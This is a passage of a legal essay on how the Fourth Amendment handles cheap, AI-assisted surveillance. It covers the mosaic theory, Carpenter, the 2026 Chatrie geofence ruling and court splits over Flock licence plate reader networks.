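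Surveys would correct that mistake. But if people became resigned to constant monitoring, a good survey would show it, and a court that reads the standard empirically would have to lower protection accordingly. Courts can avoid that result only by applying a normative standard.

### Equilibrium-adjustment

Kerr is more optimistic about how courts respond to technology. In a 2011 article and his book *The Digital Fourth Amendment* (2025), he argues that when technology greatly expands what the police can do, courts can restore the earlier limits by adopting a stricter rule. When it greatly helps criminals, courts can loosen the rules. He calls this equilibrium-adjustment. If courts do it reliably, the erosion argument fails, because judges notice and restore the lost protection.

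In *Kyllo*, the Court tightened the rule. Agents in a parked car could learn things that once required entering the house, and the Court required a warrant for this. *Carroll v. United States* (1925) is an example of loosening. During Prohibition, federal agents stopped a car they believed was carrying liquor and searched it without a warrant. Unlike a house, a car can leave the state while an officer seeks a warrant, so the Court allowed officers to search a vehicle without one if they had probable cause.

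Restoring a balance requires a date when the balance was right, and the cases use different ones. *Kyllo* refers to the adoption of the Fourth Amendment, while Justice Alito's opinion in *Jones* compares GPS tracking with police work before the digital age. The choice matters because a court that took 2014 as its baseline would treat GPS tracking as ordinary, even though Bankston and Soltani estimate that the covert pursuit Alito had in mind cost about 770 times as much.

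Judges must also decide when a change is large enough to call for a new rule. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's book in the *Michigan Law Review*, objects that no clear line exists. On Kerr's account, a court that applies an old rule to a new technology has reasoned by analogy, and a court that makes a new rule has adjusted. The account fits either result, so the reviewer considers it virtually unfalsifiable. Kerr himself describes the inquiry as intuitive, a search for a "ballpark level of limits on police power".

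He presents *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court's first ruling on phone location records, as a prominent example of equilibrium-adjustment, yet he thinks it was wrong because the records were not precise enough to justify a new rule. He and a majority of the Court thus disagreed about whether to adjust for the same technology. Courts do sometimes restore lost protection, as they did in *Kyllo* and *Carpenter*, but this disagreement makes the theory a poor basis for predicting that they will do so next time.

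Courts also adjust the standard late. The ruling in Kyllo came more than nine years after the scan of his home. Google received its first geofence warrant, a demand for data on every phone near a crime scene, in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Supreme Court did not rule on the method until June 2026. By then Google had moved the data onto users' own devices and said it could no longer answer such demands. Alito, dissenting, called the procedure "now-obsolete". The majority's reasoning will affect other location data, but it came too late to help most people affected by the earlier demands, because courts often admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a warrant later found invalid.

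AI is likely to widen the gap between how common a method is when the police use it and how common it is when a court rules on it. If the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling fivefold a year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, it will drop by a factor of 125 in three years, and a single appeal can last longer than that. A method that was expensive and rare when the police used it could easily be cheap and routine by the time of the judgment.

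Some surveillance methods never come before a judge, so judges don't know that these methods have changed the balance and cannot restore it. Kerr would leave government purchases of private data outside the Fourth Amendment for now, partly because few court cases involve them. According to *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, there are few cases because agencies go to great lengths to keep their purchases out of court documents, and some sellers forbid them by contract to mention the data in legal proceedings.

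### Gorsuch's objection and the case for keeping *Katz*

Justice Gorsuch agreed in *Chatrie* that the police had conducted a search, but he rejected the *Katz* test that the majority used to reach that result. The test may depend on the expectations people actually have, he wrote, or on those they should have. "In truth, nobody knows." He thinks the Court is the wrong body to decide either question, because judges are not equipped to find out what most Americans think and it is not their job to enforce their own views of what Americans ought to expect.

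This objection has some force because judges may consider such a wide range of facts. Alito's dissent lists nine properties of a technology that the Court has weighed in past cases: capabilities, prevalence, costliness, conspicuousness, intrusiveness, precision, accuracy, security and comprehensiveness. Several of these change as a product matures, and there is no formula for weighing them. Jacob Sullum (2026) points out in the magazine *Reason* that this approach has led the Court to find no reasonable expectation of privacy in household rubbish, bank records or a yard seen from a low-flying aircraft, but to find one in phone location records that users shared with Google.

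Gorsuch would ask instead whether the police searched something that belongs to the person. The Fourth Amendment protects "papers" and "effects", and he considers a record of someone's movements that person's effect even if Google stores it. Users could review, edit, export and delete the record, and Google called it "your" information in its terms. Many states also treat computer data as property.

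Under the property-based approach, protection does not erode just because a surveillance device becomes popular, since people still own their property. But it can erode when a company rewrites its terms. The approach also offers little protection against inference. Alito argued that even if Chatrie owned his location files, he did not own the facts about where he had been. When a model infers someone's habit or illness from other people's records, that information may never have been in the person's own papers or effects.

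The majority in *Chatrie* kept *Katz*, noting that the Court has applied it for some 60 years and that property law already influences which expectations count as reasonable. Chemerinsky (2025) also defends *Katz* as the proper framework, and worries that a Court concerned only with property would protect people less against new technology. Other defenders respond to the charge that the standard is vague. They argue that courts have applied it to houses, cars, borders and checkpoints for over half a century, and that fairly definite rules now cover most situations. An officer at a checkpoint, for example, can follow those rules without working out what society expects.

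That is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody can predict the outcome, but it does little to prevent erosion, because a settled rule preserves the factual assumptions of the time when judges made it. The rule that police may watch whatever is visible from the street was clear enough to decide *Tuggle*, but judges developed it when watching a house for 18 months required many officers.

A rule avoids this weakness if it does not refer to cost or popularity. *Chatrie* comes close, since under it police conduct a search whenever they obtain phone location records from a company, however short the period and however many people use the service. But judges must then defend where they draw the rule's boundary. Alito asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, which can be just as revealing, and the majority did not answer. It is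 also unclear whether the rule covers a detective who uses a model to work out a suspect's movements from publicly posted photographs, since the detective has not demanded records from anyone.

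## The mosaic theory: when many small observations count as a search

Courts have traditionally examined an investigation one step at a time. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) calls this the sequential approach. If an officer in an apartment moves stereo equipment to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court decides separately whether the moving was a search and whether the writing was. If no single step was a search, the investigation as a whole was not one either, however much the police learned.

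Under the mosaic theory, a court can treat many observations together as a search even if none of them is a search alone. Someone who sees a man walk into a clinic once learns little about him, but someone who sees him go there every Thursday for three months can infer that he is probably being treated for a chronic illness. The theory therefore gives people some protection against inference, unlike the sequential approach, which assesses each step separately. Judges who apply it have to decide how many observations amount to a search, and that number falls as inference improves.

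### From *Maynard* to *Carpenter*

The theory entered Fourth Amendment law in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Police who suspected Antoine Jones of dealing cocaine had attached a GPS device to his car and tracked it for 28 days. The government relied on *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which officers had used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court had held that this was not a search because the car was in plain view on public roads.

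The appeals judges agreed that a stranger might see any one of Jones's journeys, but they thought there was practically no chance that anyone would see a whole month of them. A month of journeys also reveals habits that a single journey does not. The judges noted that watching someone continuously for a week takes several officers, while an extra week of GPS tracking costs almost nothing. Kerr named the theory in a blog post that day.

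When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), the majority relied on the physical intrusion of attaching the device to the car and did not rule on the mosaic theory. Five justices endorsed some form of it in two separate opinions. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, said that the greatest protections of privacy before computers had been practical, and he based what people could expect of the police on how costly it had been to follow a car. Justice Sotomayor was also worried about abuse. She wrote that GPS tracking, being cheap and secret, escapes the ordinary checks of limited police budgets and public hostility. Alito's argument would weaken if people came to expect constant tracking, but Sotomayor's worry about abuse would remain.

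Alito wrote that the tracking had "surely" become a search before the four-week mark, but he did not say on which day. Justice Scalia replied for the majority that nobody had explained why four weeks was too long. The FBI's general counsel soon told a law school audience that the two opinions were causing significant turmoil inside the bureau.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court applied similar reasoning to phone records. Police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies had ordered two wireless carriers to hand over a suspect's cell-site records, which show which cell tower his phone connected to and when. The records located him an average of 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The majority repeated Alito's point about the past cost of tracking. It added that officers must choose whom to follow before they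 use a GPS device, whereas phone companies keep records on everyone. Police can therefore reconstruct the past movements of a person they had no reason to suspect at the time, which they could not have done before at any price.

The Court's holding covered seven days of these records, but the Court didn't explain why seven days mattered. One carrier had produced 127 days of records, the police had asked the other for seven, and the justices treated the lower figure as enough to decide the case.

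Lower courts then had to decide how much the amount of data mattered. Dorf on Law's *What is Fourth Amendment Law Going Forward?* (2026) identifies three factors they used most often: how revealing the information was, how much of it the police sought, and whether the person had disclosed it voluntarily. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a survey of these decisions in the *Texas Law Review*, found that many courts focused on the nature of the information. It favors this approach because judges can draw a clear line between types of data more easily than between amounts.

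### Kerr's objections

Kerr sympathises with the aim of the mosaic theory, which he regards as a form of equilibrium-adjustment, but he argues that courts should reject it, mainly because it would raise many new questions for judges. They would have to decide how long surveillance must last before it becomes a search, which methods count towards the total, and whether to add together the work of different officers and separate investigations.

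Suppose a court allows up to seven days of tracking without a warrant. Detectives obtain four days of a suspect's phone locations, four days of footage from street cameras and four days of card payments. Each is under the limit, but together they cover 12 days. The court must decide whether card payments are tracking, and whether to count the footage if another agency collected it a year earlier for a different case. Such questions would arise much more often with AI, because a model can combine whatever the police have on anyone, whereas few suspects were worth the effort when a detective had to do it by hand.

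Kerr also asks how officers could describe a mosaic in a warrant, which must specify what they will search, and whether courts should exclude the resulting evidence. He expected judges to take so many years to answer such questions that the technology would be obsolete by then, and he feared that legislatures would delay privacy statutes in the meantime. He would rather have courts rule that a particular step is always a search, as the Supreme Court did with the microphone in *Katz*.

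His alternative suits cases where the police obtain sensitive information in one identifiable step, such as a demand to a phone company. It offers little when each step is innocuous and only the combination is revealing, which is the problem the mosaic theory was meant to address.

### Setting the limit by what a machine can infer

In *When Enough Is Enough* (2014), Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues tried to answer Scalia's question of why four weeks of tracking is too long. They proposed measuring what machine learning can predict about a person from a given amount of location data. A court would choose a level of accuracy, and collecting enough data to predict more accurately than that would require a warrant.

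For this to work, prediction accuracy should rise in steps as data accumulates, so that the limit is not arbitrary. It did so in the cited experiments. Predictions of who someone's partner was became much more accurate after five days of data. Predictions of ethnicity hardly improved for five weeks, then jumped, and jumped again after 28 weeks.

The same results show why the proposal is hard to apply. A limit based on identifying a person's partner would be five days, and one based on inferring ethnicity would be five weeks, so somebody still has to decide which facts matter and how accurate a guess must be before it invades privacy. The limit also depends on the model. If a better model can identify a partner from two days of data, the police would need a warrant after two days, and an officer would have to follow machine learning research to know the current rule. Bellovin and colleagues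 partly anticipated this problem and wanted any rule to allow for foreseeable improvements, including future algorithms applied to old data. But a court that allowed for enough improvement would set a limit close to zero.

Very few observations were already enough to identify people. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which gave locations only by the hour and to the nearest antenna. They picked a few points of time and place at random from each person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained the same points. Four points singled out about 95 percent of people, and two were enough for more than half.

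A simple calculation shows why so few points are needed. Suppose one person in 100 is near a given antenna at a given hour, and people's movements are independent. (The rate is invented, and neighbours' movements are not in fact independent.) Among 1.5 million people, one point fits 15,000, two points fit 150, three fit one or two, and a fourth almost always leaves only the person in question.

Even when a person's record is unique in a dataset, an investigator still needs outside information, such as a home address or a dated photograph, to find out whose it is. The number of points needed to single out a record has probably not changed much since 2013, because it depends mainly on how people move. But finding the outside information has become far cheaper, now that AI agents can search a person's posts for a few dollars.

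The seven days in *Carpenter* contained about 700 location points, at 101 a day. A limit at that level would still let police single people out with four points. Any rule that permits a fixed quantity of data permits more intrusion each year, because investigators can infer more from it.

### *Chatrie v. United States*

On 20 May 2019 a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage suggested that he had been talking on a phone beforehand, but the police could not identify him. In June they obtained a geofence warrant that required Google to search its Location History records. When a user switched on this service, it logged the phone's position about every two minutes, to within around 20 metres. A circle of that radius is less than 1/250 the size of the smallest area in *Carpenter*.

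The police drew a circle with a 150-metre radius around the credit union, and the circle also included a church. Google then supplied data in three stages.

| Stage | What Google supplied | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions inside the circle from 4:20 to 5:20 p.m., without names | 19 |
| 2 | Positions anywhere from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

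One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. The officers had first asked for further data on all 19 users, and narrowed their request only because Google insisted. The second stage showed some users' trips to homes, a school and a hospital. Leaving out names gave these people limited protection, since a trip that ends at a house points to the few people who live there.

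Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the evidence. The judge found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. On appeal, a panel of the Fourth Circuit ruled that no search had occurred. The full court then split seven to seven on that question and upheld the decision to admit the evidence in a single sentence.

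On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch reached the same result on property-law grounds. The government had asked the Court to let police obtain location data for a limited period without triggering the Fourth Amendment, arguing that two hours of data reveal little about anyone's life. The majority refused to exempt any period.

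Police can use even a short record to find out who visited a psychiatrist, a defence lawyer or a political rally. More broadly, the majority reasoned that the amount of information has never decided whether the police have searched. The recordings in *Katz* lasted only 18 minutes, and an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees nothing but a rug has still searched the house. Taking only two hours of data does not make it any less a search, because the police picked those hours, with hindsight, from a record of everything. Kagan considered this "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit".

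The majority also described how a free period would work in practice. If it lasted six hours, could an officer request data from 6 a.m. to noon and again from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Could state and federal investigators each take six hours? Kerr had raised much the same questions about duration and grouping 14 years earlier. The majority avoided having to answer them for phone location by setting the free period at zero.

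Gorsuch asked why following Chatrie digitally for two hours invaded his privacy when an officer could have tailed him for two hours without a search. The past cost of tracking supports either side, depending on the comparison. Bankston and Soltani estimate that covert pursuit with five cars costs $275 an hour, so tailing a known suspect for two hours would cost $550, which a police department can afford. But police did not know whom to tail on the afternoon of the robbery, and by June no amount of spending on physical surveillance could have recovered his earlier movements. The majority made this second comparison, stressing that Location History lets police reconstruct anyone's movements after the fact with no real effort, including movements inside private buildings.

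The government's other main argument was that Chatrie had volunteered his data, so the third-party doctrine applied. The majority rejected it, following *Carpenter*. Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on without telling them in the prompt how often it would record their position, and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Kagan added that almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email or saving a photo, requires some kind of opt-in, so opting in cannot by itself remove their Fourth Amendment protection. The majority did not overrule the cases on bank records and dialled numbers.

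Alito, who had written the opinion about cost in *Jones*, dissented. He thought *Carpenter* depended on the length of the record, how much of a person's life it covered, and the fact that nobody can use a phone without creating cell-site records. Chatrie's case was weaker on all three because the police had obtained two hours of data, centred on a public place, from a service that most Google account holders did not use. If the data had shown Chatrie inside a private building, Alito would have excluded that part and admitted the rest. Justice Thomas joined only the part of the dissent arguing that the Court should not have taken the case. Justice Barrett wrote that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements to Google.

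The majority left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant made the search lawful, which requires probable cause and a sufficiently specific description at each of the three stages. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that the second and third stages failed because the officers chose which users to examine without going back to a magistrate. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the good-faith exception will almost certainly defeat Chatrie's claim even if the Fourth Circuit finds the warrant invalid.

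Another open question is how many people the police searched. Google had to look through the records of hundreds of millions of users to find the 19. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Revised Version of "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2025), which presents a draft paper by Kerr, reports that courts disagree about how much of a "search" occurs when the government scans a massive database. If the scan counts as a search of every user in the database, it is hard to see how police could show probable cause for it.

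### Whether a rule about phone location replaces the mosaic

For phone location records, the amount of data no longer determines whether the police need a warrant. *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, by the law firm Stevens & Lee, therefore suggests that the ruling may be "the practical end" of the mosaic theory. Criminal defence lawyers are already relying on the removal of the seven-day threshold. The US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) sees a strong argument that police also conduct a search when they obtain a list of every device that connected to certain cell towers, even if the list covers a small area and a short time.

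This rule takes the form Kerr recommended in 2012, since one identifiable step is now always a search, but Kerr disagrees that this step should count as one. Matthew Tokson points out in Dorf on Law's *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (2026) that Kerr's recent book argued against any protection for geofence data because users disclose it voluntarily.

The majority still reasoned about accumulation, however. It objected to the police taking two hours of data largely because they could have taken any hours from a complete record. In Stanford Law School's *In Lillick Chair Lecture, Orin Kerr Examines the Fourth Amendment Challenges* (2026), Kerr describes this as a shift from how much the government learned to what the technology can do. Judges may now consider the mosaic the police could assemble as well as the one they did assemble.

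Daniel Solove (2026) argues in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* that the quantity of data still matters. He finds three grounds for protection in *Chatrie*, each sufficient on its own: the type of data, the method of surveillance, or the gathering of an "exhaustive chronicle" of someone's life. On his reading, the mosaic theory survives as one of several routes to protection, and it would matter most for data that no court has yet placed in a protected category. This seems more accurate than saying the theory is over, because the holding covers only phone location and the majority did not reject the idea that small observations can add up.

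These readings lead to different results for other records. Suppose the police ask an online shop for one customer's purchases on a single afternoon. If *Chatrie* is only about phone location, they need no warrant. If it is about any database from which police could reconstruct a person's life, they probably need one. If the total amount of data is what counts, one afternoon is too little to require one. Kerr expects courts to move towards either full protection or almost none, and the first rulings on licence plate reader networks have split.

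A rule based on the type of data does not weaken when four points reveal what once took 400, because it never let the police collect any amount of that data without a warrant. But a model can also infer one type of data from another. Card payments show which shop a person was in and at what time, so a model can reconstruct much of a day's movements from them. The police can still obtain bank records without a warrant under *Miller*, so they could learn roughly where someone had been without requesting the data that *Chatrie* protects. Alito raised a version of this problem when he wondered which rule applies to location data from a mobile payment service.

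### Analysis of data the police already hold

As courts have used them, the mosaic theory and the rule in *Chatrie* both apply when the police obtain information. The courts in *Maynard* and *Carpenter* counted days of tracking or records. In *Chatrie* the search took place when officers obtained the data from Google. Neither approach clearly covers what the police later do with information they obtained lawfully.

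Imagine a city police department that has kept eight years of witness statements, parking tickets, emergency calls and body-camera video, all of it lawfully collected. The video alone runs to 100,000 hours. At $50 an hour, paying people to watch it would cost $5 million, so nobody does. Then the department buys a model that can go through the whole archive in a week and list the residents who probably use drugs, with the evidence for each. (The department and its figures are invented.)

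The sequential approach gives these residents no protection. The department obtained each record without an unlawful search, reading its own files is not a new search, and all nine justices accepted in *Kyllo* that an inference alone is not a search. *Chatrie* does not obviously help either, because the department has not demanded phone location data from anyone. A court applying the mosaic theory could consider all the records together, but the department had the same records the day before it bought the model, which only reduced the work of reading them.

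The mosaic theory could in principle cover this case, since the intrusion it identifies comes from combining facts, but a court would have to treat running the model as a separate step. In 2012, Kerr listed the stage of surveillance at which a mosaic search occurs among the unsettled questions. He returned to the problem in a lecture published as Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), saying that connecting pieces of information used to count as good police work and that courts now have to ask when a combination becomes a search. A detective who remembers two old reports and sees that they describe the same man has surely not searched anybody. A model that compares every report with every other does the same thing millions of times, and a court that wanted to distinguish the two would again have to decide how much comparison amounts to a search.

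Defence lawyers could point to *Chatrie*'s emphasis on capability and argue that a searchable archive about a whole city is as dangerous in police hands as in Google's. Legal Theory Blog's *Wrench on Chatrie and the Roberts Court's New Katz* (2026) summarises an article by John Wrench, who argues that older precedents now extend to new contexts only where their reasoning fits the principles the Court has drawn from the founding era. If he is right, a court might decline to apply the remark about inference in *Kyllo*, which concerned agents interpreting one heat scan, to a model analysing millions of records.

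Courts also have a precedent for treating the later use of information separately from its collection. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York held that when agents query a database of communications the government lawfully collected for foreign intelligence, the query needs its own justification under the Fourth Amendment. But those agents were retrieving the contents of private messages. The court did not decide whether the police need a warrant to infer new facts from tickets, statements and video they were already free to examine.

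## No protection for what is seen in public places

The US Supreme Court has long allowed the police to watch whatever people expose to public view. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), it held that someone driving on public roads has "no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another", because anyone who wants to look can see where the car goes. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), it applied the same idea to police who flew over a fenced yard and saw marijuana plants, reasoning that any passenger who glanced down could have seen them too.

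The rule set no limit on how much the police could watch, but watching took effort. In *Knotts*, officers hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform that they suspected would be used to make drugs. They lost sight of the car when the driver took evasive action, and they needed a helicopter to find the signal again. In *Ciraolo*, they needed an aircraft and a pilot. Because watching took this much trouble, police usually had a reason to watch someone in public, even though the law didn't require one.

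A licence plate reader network removes most of that expense. Its roadside cameras log every passing vehicle in a database that police can search, so officers can find out where a car was last week without having followed it.

### Dragnets and the planes over Baltimore

Leroy Knotts warned the Supreme Court that a ruling for the police would permit round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen without a judge's knowledge. The justices replied that there would be time enough to decide whether different principles applied if such "dragnet type law enforcement practices" ever came about, but they did not say how a later court would recognise them.

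In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three neighbouring states, considered aerial surveillance of Baltimore. A contractor's planes had filmed about 90% of the city for up to 12 hours a day, and the images stayed on its servers for 45 days. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots. A closely divided court held that police conduct a search when they access such images, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026) recounts in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, a later case about licence plate readers. The majority accepted that people expect security cameras on city streets and that an officer may tail someone for a while. But it found that a record of everyone's outdoor movements over 45 days went far beyond what the police could ordinarily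 do.

That record had large gaps. The planes did not film at night or in bad weather, and they could not see into buildings. Most tracks lasted no more than a few hours, according to the Institute for Justice's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Their Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief the public interest law firm filed in the Norfolk case. The Fourth Circuit majority did not think the gaps mattered much, because people follow routines. A dot that leaves the same house every morning is probably someone who lives there, and officers can use other tools to find a person they have lost track of. The judges therefore considered what police could infer from the images as well as what the images showed.

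Unlike Baltimore's planes, license plate readers work at night and identify a car immediately. But they record the car only when it passes a camera. Nearly every court to consider them has held that police may query the database without a warrant.

### Norfolk's 176 cameras

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over cameras from Flock Safety, the leading supplier. The cameras photograph nearly every vehicle that passes in one direction, day and night. Software reads the plate and records the make, type, colour and details such as roof racks and bumper stickers. Officers can search the pictures by full or partial plate, by these features, or by camera and time. They can also ask for an alert when a particular car passes.

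Norfolk has 176 of these cameras in 75 clusters, since up to four cover the different directions at one intersection. Over four and a half months in early 2025, they photographed the two plaintiffs' cars about 475 and 325 times. Both cars were among the 5% with the most full plate matches, yet each averaged only two or three matches a day. On days with more than one match, successive matches were on average 3.5 miles apart for one car and 2.5 miles apart for the other, and 45 to 50 minutes apart.

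Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city in January 2026. He held that the plaintiffs could challenge the photographing and storage of their cars' movements but not the searching of the database, because the police had never looked them up. He could have ended the case on the ground that pictures nobody examines reveal nothing about anyone's movements, but he went on to consider what an officer could learn by searching the database.

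Davis concluded that Norfolk's cameras could not reveal all or nearly all of a person's movements. The phone in *Carpenter* had produced an average of 101 location records a day, 30 to 50 times as many, and had tracked its owner indoors. Davis compared the cameras' view to one of Baltimore's aerial pictures covered by black paper with 75 holes in it. He agreed with other judges that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but he found that Norfolk had not yet reached that point.

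This answer depends on how densely the city places its cameras. In a footnote, Davis wrote that the result might be different if a city had a camera at one street corner, "and the next, and the next". He thought it impossible to say how many cameras would change the result.

If 75 clusters produce 2.5 matches a day, and matches rise in proportion to clusters, then by a rough calculation Norfolk would need about 3,000 clusters to produce the 101 daily records in *Carpenter*. The city has more than nine million feet of road, or about 1,700 miles, so it would go from one cluster every 23 miles to roughly one every half mile. It would probably need more than that, because the existing cameras stand in many of the busiest places. If courts use the volume of phone records in *Carpenter* as the standard, Norfolk could expand its network many times over before a court had to stop it. But if the test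 is whether the cameras expose a driver's routine, the city may already have enough of them to do so.

### Whether inference fills the gaps

The plaintiffs argued for the second test. Their lawyers pointed out that the location records in *Carpenter* were imprecise too. The cell tower area covering one crime scene contained about 1,000 buildings, whereas a plate reader gives a car's exact position. The Supreme Court still found a search in *Carpenter*, because the police could combine the cell-site records with other information to deduce a detailed log of the man's movements.

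To measure what the cameras could reveal, the plaintiffs' expert simulated more than 15,000 car journeys within Norfolk, using planning and traffic data. About 79% passed at least one camera facing the right way. About 55% passed at least two, which gives two points on the route and the time between them. For more than a quarter of the journeys, the cameras captured enough to reconstruct at least 70% of the route.

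People also have several regular journeys, which raises the chance of being recorded. If a driver has six regular routes, each with an independent 55% chance of passing two cameras, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.45⁶, or about 99%. The expert's calculation, which used different assumptions about people's trips, gave a median of 99.4%. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because knowing part of one route out of six is far from knowing how someone lives, and two points on a road do not show where the driver stopped.

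An investigator can still learn something from the gaps between captures. The expert wrote a program that maps everywhere a person could have gone between two captures. In an invented example, a car passes one camera at 9:00 and another, three miles away, at 9:50. The drive takes ten minutes, so 40 are unaccounted for. The driver could have reached a large area in that time, but probably not a place accessible only by passing a third camera. If the same gap recurs every Thursday, an investigator can compare the remaining area with clinic hours, places of worship and the addresses of the driver's relatives. A model could do this for every car in the database, rather than only for the one suspect a detective might investigate.

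Norfolk's police already draw simpler inferences. In one case, a camera photographed a car leaving a crime scene, and officers looked up its registration and were in the suspect's driveway when he pulled in. In another, a detective testified that he had worked out a defendant's path from a series of camera images.

Davis rejected the argument, which he called a jigsaw theory. He reasoned that in *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case, the technology itself had recorded nearly all of a person's movements, and the police needed other information mainly to interpret the record. In Norfolk, they would have to tail the driver, interview people or obtain doorbell footage, and those methods would expose the driver's private life. He thought it was harder to say the cameras captured the whole of the driver's movements if the police had to do more work to fill the gaps.

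This reasoning makes human effort part of the legal test. In *Knotts*, effort limited the police in practice, but the ruling did not depend on it. Suppose Norfolk keeps its 75 clusters but buys software that uses a month of captures to estimate where each driver went. A court would have to decide whether the software is part of the camera system or a separate technique, like tailing. If it is part of the system, a software update could make the system unconstitutional even if the city added no cameras. If it is separate, only new cameras would count, however much inference improved. Davis leaned towards the second view. He considered modelling the route a driver might have taken "starkly different" from recording the journey.

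That distinction has some merit, since a model's guess may be wrong and a photograph of a plate seldom is. But the Fourth Circuit warned in the Baltimore case against excusing police from the warrant requirement merely because they still had to draw inferences, so its judges may see Norfolk's cameras differently. The plaintiffs have appealed, and the case was still pending in October 2026.

### Rulings since *Chatrie*

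Davis ruled five months before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*. He accepted that a well-placed camera might link a car to one church or business, but thought the constitutional concern was the tracking of all or nearly all of a citizen's travels. *Chatrie* weakens that point, because the justices required no minimum period and stressed how much a single visit can reveal. But they were discussing phones, which people carry inside the buildings they visit. Lower courts have disagreed about how much of the reasoning applies to cars.

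| Ruling | Date in 2026 | What the police had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Riley*, federal court, California | September | Four photographs from each of two cities | No search |
| *United States v. Kyle*, federal court, Oklahoma | 1 October | More than 50 sightings in a month | Search |
| *SIREN v. San Jose*, state court, California | 2 October | A database fed by about 500 cameras | No violation of the state constitution |
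| Judge Bill Lewis, federal court, Alabama | November | Results of a query about a suspect | No search |

*Riley* arose from two kidnappings and is unrelated to the 2014 case about phones. Orin Kerr wrote on Reason's website that *Riley* was the first ruling he knew of on Flock cameras after *Chatrie*. The court accepted that investigators could infer some of the defendant's route from the eight photographs. But it saw no sign that they could recreate his complete path, even with information from other sources, so it found no comparable threat to privacy.

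Oklahoma sheriff's deputy Freddie Alaniz was parked beside a highway when Melisa Kyle drove past. He followed her only because her car had California plates, according to *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026), and he ran the plate through Flock's database. When prompted for a reason, he typed "traffic violation" and "investigation", although he had not yet seen a violation and had nothing to investigate (Reason, *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma*, 2026). The results showed a short trip to the California border and back. He stopped her for a minor driving offence and held her until a police dog came. Officers found methamphetamine in the car.

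Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence in an Oklahoma case about Flock license plate readers. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*, quotes her objection that police can "indiscriminately and passively catalog your whereabouts over an extended period" and use the result for any purpose. Hill granted that plate readers reveal less than phones. She answered the argument that anyone can see a car on a public road by noting that phones also move through places where anyone can see their owners.

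The number of records cannot explain why Hill and Davis disagreed. At two or three matches a day, Norfolk's database held 42 to 63 records on each plaintiff over its 21-day storage period, about as many as Alaniz found on Kyle. Alaniz's results did come from several states through a national network, and he had actually looked Kyle up. *Chatrie* was also decided between the two rulings. But the main difference is that Davis asked how complete a picture of a driver the cameras gave, while Hill looked at the system itself, which collects data on everybody and gives it to an officer on demand. Under her approach, a city cannot avoid the warrant requirement just by leaving gaps between its cameras.

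The San Jose ruling went furthest in the other direction. Two nonprofits, one of them the immigrant rights group SIREN, wanted the city's police to get a warrant before searching their plate reader data. AP News' *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (2026) reports that Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj relied on a 2024 California appeals court decision about streetlight cameras in San Diego, which observed that people know they may be filmed on city streets. He rejected the argument that the number of cameras made the network more invasive. Davis's ruling could come out differently if Norfolk kept adding cameras, but El-Hajj's reasoning seems to set no limit on their number. Nishar and Crocker (2026), writing for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, object that he ignored what the Supreme Court has said about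 accumulating data on a person over time. Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026) reported in late November that the groups are appealing.

Judge Lewis in Alabama considered Hill's opinion but was not persuaded. Hill had worried that plate readers might spread until they resembled a fleet of drones over a whole city. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports Lewis's reply that a court "may not speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities". Lewis regarded each record as a snapshot of a car on a public road.

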